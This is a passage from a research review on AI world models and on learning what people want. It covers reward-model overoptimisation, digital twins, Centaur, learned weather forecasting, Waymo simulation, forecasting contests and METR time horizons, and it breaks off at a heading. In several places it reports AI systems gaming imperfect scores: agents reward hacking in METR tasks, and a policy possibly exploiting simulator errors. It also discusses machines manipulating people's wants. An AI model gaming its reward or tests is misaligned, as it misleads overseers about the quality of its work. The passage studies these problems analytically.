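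WebDreamer is close to Karnofsky's 2011 program, with a language model as `prediction_function`, and nobody had to write a simulation of the web. But a language model's predictions can depend on wording. In another part of their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. They then tested whether a model would accept the same further clues after different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, as it should. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

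Such a model could give a planner different forecasts for the same situation, depending on how somebody described it. These scores are too old to show how often current models do this. A written program avoids the problem because it computes the next state from the present one, without using the description that led there.

### Rules of thumb or a coherent model

Vafa and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks often behave as if they rely on rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others. Their Othello networks tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. When they retrained one to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but drew a board with the right legal moves. They also cite others' studies that found "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic.

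Some of their results support the other interpretation. They trained a transformer to judge which player had more discs. It reached 75 per cent accuracy when it started from random weights and 96 per cent when it started from weights trained to predict Othello moves. Predicting moves must have taught it a lot about the board that it could use for the new task.

Results from the taxi network suggest how both readings can be right. Its internal codes are similar for intersections that allow the same turns, which looks like the same confusion as in Othello. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found that it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart, and that it built its detailed map on this earlier rule of thumb. The grouping remained useful later, because a network that mistakes one intersection for a similar one will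 usually still make a legal turn.

The case for a coherent model is therefore strongest where the training data covered a small world thoroughly, and weakest where they showed only successful behaviour. This pattern should still apply to current models, since it depends more on the data than on the size of the network. It also fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which establishes the need for a world model only in agents that can handle a wide range of goals. The random player in the seven-column game shows that correct next steps are weak evidence of a coherent model, whatever produced them, and this applies as much to a model from 2026 as to one from 2024. The nonsensical laws of gravity and the balls that turned round tell us much less about current systems, because they came from small networks with particular training designs.

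An accurate implicit model can also be hard for people to use. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi network's map because they already had a correct map of Manhattan and knew the taxi's true position at every step. Researchers have no comparable reference data for most of what a language model may know.

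## Experiments and surveys on models of what people want

Researchers have no data that directly show what people want, so they test models of human wants against what people choose and say. Inferring an objective from that evidence requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### The same choices can fit opposite wants

Suppose the driver checks the bridge each morning and takes the faster route, A when it is open and B when it is closed. A navigation service that records these choices for a year could explain them in at least three ways:

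| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | How the service should help |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive early | Takes the best route for that goal | Find the fastest route |
| To arrive late | Takes the worst route for that goal | Find the slowest route |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference |

All three explanations predict every choice correctly, so another year of records won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They write a person's behaviour *π* as the result of applying a planner *p* to a reward function *R*. (Their "planner" is the person's whole way of turning wants into actions, including any mistakes.) If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

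$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who always chooses the best action for getting what they want behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action, because the two reversals cancel. Without an assumption about how people choose actions based on what they want, every reward function fits their behavior.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, much as AIXI does, and show that this doesn't help. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, and a program that explains the behaviour as habit is among the shortest because it only has to reproduce the behaviour.

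The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate a person's wants from their errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that recovers what those people really wanted has to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it.

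They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. The usual assumption is that people choose somewhat at random but pick better options more often. It fails when errors are systematic. If a hidden sign makes the driver miss the same turning every day, a system that assumes random errors will infer that the driver prefers the longer route.

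One reply is that the same problem may arise in physics. Simplicity alone may not separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, yet physicists manage to separate them. But a physicist who divides the two oddly can still predict the movements of objects in the sky, while a service that confuses people's wants with their errors drives them to the wrong place. Another reply is that people may not have a reward function in their heads, in which case there is no single true answer to recover.

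Armstrong and Mindermann offer the most practical reply to their own theorem. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that make this possible. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of these assumptions, which would explain how GPT-4 could give sensible answers about what people want even though the theorem holds.

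### From comparisons to a score

Developers of language models mostly don't infer wants from everyday behaviour. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score *r*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry formula:

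$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)/\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how noisy people's choices are. With *β* = 1, if 80 of 100 people prefer the first answer to the second, the formula fits when the first answer's score is ln(80/20) = 1.39 higher. If 60 of 100 people prefer the second answer to a third, the second answer's score is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than the third's. The first answer's score is then 1.79 higher than the third's, so the formula predicts that 86 of 100 people would prefer the first answer to the third, although nobody has compared the two.

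Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained network, called a reward model, can then score answers that no person has seen. In a second stage, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The formula assumes that disagreement comes from random errors, which are more common when two answers are nearly equal. But an 80 to 20 result produces the same scores whether 100 people all mildly prefer the first answer, or 80 firmly prefer it and 20 firmly prefer the other. A system trained hard to maximize these scores will always give the first answer, which in the second case is wrong for a fifth of its users.

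Scores can't represent every pattern of preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first answer to the second, 60 per cent the second to the third, and 60 per cent the third to the first, the formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a tie for every pair.

### Training too hard on the score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect score. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its judgements as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

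The simplest method they used is *best-of-n*. The language model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. A standard measure of how far this moves the system from its original behaviour is

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

and Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model (this *β* has nothing to do with the noise in the previous formula). With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

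| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

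The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall, because independent bell-curve noise in the scores would slow the rise in true quality but never reverse it. So the reward models must have had another kind of error, such as a tendency to overrate certain unusual answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A common safeguard, penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour, worked no better in these experiments than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same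 formula describes these methods.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their simplified setting, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the square of the distance *d*, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request, the average gain in true quality is at most

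$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly as data is added. Even if every answer were relevant to every request, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 24 per cent. The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, since *K* should grow in step with the logarithm of the data. For best-of-*n*, doubling the comparisons lets a developer choose from about twice as many answers.

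In a test of the rule, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the people, and three current models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters imitated it using up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of the logarithm explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted significantly better than the alternatives tested.

Neither study accounts for people holding minority views or changing their minds after hearing an argument. The large reward model gives each answer a fixed rating, though Aouad and colleagues also tried adding random errors to its choices. These experiments show how hard it is to learn a consistent objective from limited data, and learning from people is presumably harder.

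### Agents built from interviews

A reward model usually averages over everyone who rated the answers, but some researchers try to predict particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test, games and experiments, which showed how consistently they gave the same answers.

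The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each person, the researchers gave the model some information and told it to answer as that person would. They removed the survey questions they were testing from this information, as well as test questions that overlapped with the interview. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, the shares of matching answers were:

| Source of the answer | Matches the person |
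|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, given both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model with both sources was 92 per cent as accurate as the people themselves, but giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75 per cent by that measure. Measured more fairly, from that baseline, the model covered two-thirds of the distance to people's own consistency. This is a substantial improvement, and demographic facts alone achieved almost none of it.

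The interview and survey didn't improve the model's predictions in the economic games, where people decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. The simulated players also stayed closer than real players to the choices that earn the most.

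Simulations can predict individuals accurately and still misrepresent the group. With both sources of information, the simulated answers varied 87 per cent as much as the real ones. They also overstated the link between people's attitudes and their politics, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. In the five experiments, the simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher who used the simulated effects to choose the sample size for a real experiment would recruit far too few people.

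### Digital twins and the average person

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that has a person's earlier answers and responds on that person's behalf. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test than questions from a well-known survey. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and measured 164 outcomes.

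The study scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
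|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about a person barely improved accuracy. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

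The group averages were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation per question. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error from asking ten people, so a researcher may learn about as much about the average from thousands of twins as from ten real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a high score for predicting answers doesn't show how many fewer real people a study would need.

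In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four public datasets, including that of Peng and colleagues. They compared the twin models with a rule that predicts everyone will give the average human answer to each question. The rule was more accurate on all four datasets.

The average can be hard to beat because people's answers are partly random. Ahn and colleagues measured this randomness using a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Suppose the average rating of jazz is 50 out of 100 and one listener gives it 80. The deviation of 30 might reflect a lasting taste or that day's mood. Across all the questions, 39 per cent of the variation in such deviations was not stable.

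Nearly all of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more and coriander less than most people do, without giving generally high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. So people's unpredictability wasn't the main reason the twins failed.

Training a model on human answers made its answers vary more, but the variation did not match the differences between individual people. In the data of Peng and colleagues, the spread of the model's answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, while the share of individual variation that it captured through question-specific tastes fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests. Most of the models it examined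 stayed close to how people are generally expected to score, so a low average error was not evidence that they had captured the individual.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations clearly beat always guessing the most common answer. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the participants had discussed at length. Their interviews directly contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset, where the model recovered a fair amount about people's support for policies but almost nothing on other questions. A model can predict a person's wants fairly well from relevant information, but it can't use a personality test to predict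 whether they like coriander.

Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Richer information may shrink these gaps. In the study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points when the model had interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, so part of the remaining gap may come from the people and not the model. However, the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

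### Centaur and the next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a model of what people do in experiments rather than what they say in surveys. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each session out as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the participants' choices.

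Researchers tested Centaur on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. It typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice a person made, compared with 0.57 for models that psychologists had built for the specific experiments. It did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option.

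Critics soon questioned what Centaur had learned. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so their past choices are a good guide to the next one whatever the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models even without a description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur should then have predicted J every time. Instead, it mostly kept predicting the original participants' choices, less accurately than before but still better than the specialised models.

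A broader test partly answers the criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text. When they hid what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only their past choices, the models lost 76 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. They also found that models with about a billion parameters could match Centaur on familiar experiments, but larger models were much better on new ones.

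A more serious problem for planning appears when the model runs by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game with two options, one of which pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds, the payoff rates swap. A rule that always predicts the player's previous choice does well on a real player, because it is wrong mainly around the switch. But if the rule plays the game, it never switches. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices better than the untrained Llama, but when it played on its own it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

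Binz and colleagues reported human-like play in a similar game, with average rewards of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues later tested the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. Both results can be right, because similar total rewards can come from different behaviour. A planner that has to predict how someone will react over many steps needs a model that reproduces the behaviour itself.

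Centaur also had no data on how one person behaves across many different experiments. So for *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people do several tasks each, and trained a model to predict each person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model predicted choices better than Centaur did, but the gain was small and depended on having the same person's earlier choices. For social decisions predicted from a different kind of task, the typical probability assigned to the person's actual choice rose from 0.30 to 0.31.

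*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition. The objection is more serious for a machine that has to serve people, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine could predict everything a person will do, as a perfect Centaur would, and still be unable to tell what the person wants.

### Wants that change, conflict or depend on the question

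All these tests treat a recorded answer or choice as the correct one, but participants in the study by Park and colleagues changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks. Some of these changes were surely slips and others may have been real changes of mind, and a repeated survey can't separate the two. Simulated people can also be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a consistency of 0.92 for answers simulated with Mistral Large 3, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people.

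Asking people what they want can partly create their answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order. The experiment with social security numbers raises the same problem for prices. If a person would pay more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, there may have been no true price beforehand for a model to learn.

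Choices can also conflict in a way that no objective fits. In a well-known example, the Allais paradox, somebody first chooses between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million and then the chance of five million. With *U* for the value of each amount in millions, the first choice requires

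$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this paradox in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A good enough model could predict the answers before and after the argument. Somebody would still have to decide which of them the machine should act on.

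What people say can also differ from what they do. Peng and colleagues found that twins were especially poor at predicting answers to questions where one response looks more respectable, and tended to give that response. A machine that learned from such answers might act on the wants a person would like to appear to have. If it learned from the person's choices instead, it would pick up habits and mistakes that the person regrets.

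A machine that acts on people's wants can also change them. For example, a navigation service could raise its ratings by finding better routes or by getting drivers used to worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by the standard of their own reward function. Applying this definition would require knowing that reward function first.

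## Evidence from predictive systems and agents in use

People already act on computer predictions every day. Weather centres and driverless-car companies use explicit world models that they can run and check against what happens. The AI systems that forecast political events or write software mostly rely on what a language model has learned about the world. All of these systems operate in conditions that no experimenter chose, but nobody can rerun a storm or a car journey with only the model changed.

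### Weather forecasts learned from old weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes. A single cloud is smaller than a box, so scientists have to approximate its effects. Over decades of this work, the useful range of forecasts grew by about one day every ten years.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from weather records covering 1979 to 2017. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, each described by 227 numbers at each of about a million points. Repeating this step 40 times produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of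 1,380 measures.

Its training penalised the square of each error, which rewards hedging. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. Forecasting 20 for both gives an average squared error of 400 per town, while forecasting 40 for one and 0 for the other gives an expected 800. The hedged forecast scores better, but an official who closes roads at 30 millimetres would close none, even in the town that gets 40. Newer systems such as GenCast therefore generate many separate forecasts, each with the storm in a definite place.

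The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model into operation in February 2025 and a version that generates many forecasts in July. It reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures and kept its physics-based model running. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast that needs 0.3 per cent of the computing used by its physics-based model. It predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the physics-based model but their strength worse. The service also combines learned and physics-based forecasts, and on most measures the combination beats either kind alone.

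Learned models do worst on weather more extreme than any in their training data. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model was consistently more accurate than several learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The more the heat exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested the cause by removing all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data. The network then couldn't forecast the strongest storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, it could still forecast some there, evidently from what it had learned elsewhere. The video generators in laboratory tests likewise handled new combinations but failed outside the familiar range.

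In weeks, a network learned to predict most weather better than equations that scientists had refined for decades. It learned from historical records, not raw measurements. ECMWF made those records by fitting a physics-based model to scattered observations, and a similar process supplies the starting point for each day's forecast. People had therefore already chosen the variables and filled in the gaps. Weather is also an easy case because a forecast doesn't change the storm, and no planner searches for actions that the model overrates.

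### Driving in simulation and on roads

A driverless car has a planner, and the people around it respond to what it does. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has run its driving software for billions of miles in simulation, partly because serious crashes are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

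The simplest simulation replays a recorded journey with new software controlling the car. This soon becomes unrealistic because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run straight into it, which a real driver would probably avoid. Waymo therefore trains networks to make simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react. It runs a public contest for such networks. Each entry produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, and software scores how probable those versions make what the road users actually did. In February 2026 Waymo announced a generator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera and laser-scanner data for scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

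Simulators can also train the driving software. In 2022 Waymo researchers trained a policy to imitate more than 100,000 miles of human driving, then had it practise by trial and error in simulation. In the hardest situations it failed 38 per cent less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. The researchers measured failures in simulation too, so some of the improvement may come from the policy exploiting the simulator's errors.

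For another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided the collision in all 52 simulations. When the software replaced the other driver, it avoided the collision in 32 of 39. The simulations couldn't include new crashes that the software might cause on trips where people had driven safely.

A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver. It found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with about 78. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than average drivers where they operate, but much weaker evidence for the simulator, because the result also depends on the sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and years of road testing.

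Direct evidence that simulation predicts real driving is scarce. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues tested a company's driving software in a simulator and then on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. Of the situations that were safe in simulation, 93 per cent were also safe on the track, while 62.5 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. The simulator was informative, but there were few runs and they covered only simple encounters. A company could provide a better test by publishing its simulated crash rate before it opened in a new city, so that outsiders could compare it with the crashes that followed.

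Simulators can miss problems that appear on the road. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem. The same month, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's simulator had represented the buses badly or the planner had responded badly to a correct prediction.

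Self-driving cars are partial evidence against Tallinn's doubt about predicting a world full of intelligent agents. Engineers can model people well enough for these cars to share a road with them, at least when the predictions cover a few seconds and traffic rules limit what people do.

### Forecasting what people and governments will do

Forecasting contests cover months instead of seconds. On Metaculus, a website that runs them, contestants give probabilities for questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date. Questions can be yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numeric. Metaculus scores the forecasts once the outcome is known.

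A typical AI entrant is a language model with a program around it that collects news and prompts the model for a forecast. Nobody wrote a model of Tesla or OpenAI for these systems. Metaculus instructs its own entrants to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about, and tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

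AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. A month earlier, they held first, fourth and fifth place, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches because the contests don't pit a fixed group of people against a fixed group of machines. Cup rankings also reward answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one AI came 37th of 551 entrants in the Summer 2025 Cup, but was also 37th when counting only the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

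A separate Metaculus contest makes a stricter comparison, between ten professional forecasters and the ten AI systems that did best on other questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the machines. For a yes-or-no question it combines each team's answers by taking the median, then scores the machines by

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{pro}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. If the machines gave 70 per cent to an event and the professionals 80, the machines score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't.

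*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average for each season. The last column of the table converts this average into the probability the machines gave to the true outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave to it, as if every question were yes-or-no.

| Season | AI team's score | Share of the professionals' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
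| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be slightly better. Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 machines scored −12.08, so adding more machines didn't help. In spring the professionals had done better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the machines often won by larger margins.

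Some of the machines' skill may come from copying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a benchmark where some questions come with a prediction market's current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system could simply repeat that price, and that many of the questions are easy to answer from sports or climate records. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but *The copier line* gives its objection some support. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The Metaculus contest prevents the most direct copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts, though a system that searches the web may still find betting odds.

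Forecasting events well is only part of what a planner needs. A planner must also predict what would follow each possible action, and most contest questions are only about what will happen. A central bank that wants to know how a rate cut would affect unemployment needs two forecasts, one with the cut and one without. After it decides, only the forecast for the option it chose can be scored. The contests therefore show that language models have learned a lot about how public affairs usually go, but they leave the models' predictions about the effects of actions largely untested.

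### Agents that work for a day without a separate model

Software agents do act, and their record is the strongest challenge to the claim that the model is the hard part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which in a simple form is

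$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the person's time, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 95 per cent of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

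The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

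The case against the claim is that these agents now do work that takes skilled people more than a day, though nobody gave them a `prediction_function`. Their developers trained language models to predict text, trained them further on tasks, and connected them to a computer. A separately built world model therefore can't be necessary for this work.

One reply, based on the theorem of Richens and colleagues, is that agents with such a wide range of abilities must contain an implicit world model. Someone who gives this reply can still claim that capable agents need knowledge of the world, but must concede that nobody has to build that knowledge by hand.

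A stronger reply is that a software agent can check its actions by carrying them out. It can change a program, run the tests, read the error and undo the change, so it needs less foresight than it would in surgery or central banking, where second tries are rare. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the agent gets each one right nine times in ten. Without checks, it finishes correctly 12 per cent of the time. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can try each step up to three times, that rises to 98 per cent. If the tests catch only half the mistakes, it is 34 per cent.

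Checks also help during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress in programming and mathematics, where software can easily mark the answers, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests that depend more on judgement. In one, AI systems designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year ago were clearly below it.

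Results from ordinary work are also lower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI published about its own researchers' use of agents. Extending the trend gives the best models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while OpenAI's figures imply about 12 minutes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different models, but it is still 33-fold when the models are the same. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

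The ability to run code doesn't explain all the differences, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises the same figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Agents can run that code too, but they may lack good tests for it or knowledge of a large system that no single test reveals. In the second case, the difficulty would again lie in modelling.

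METR's procedure also shows that an exact environment doesn't solve the problem of specifying what people want. Its reviewers have to check the agents' runs for reward hacking, and METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A computer follows its rules exactly, so these failures come from the gap between the test and what its author wanted.

### Failures that leave no record

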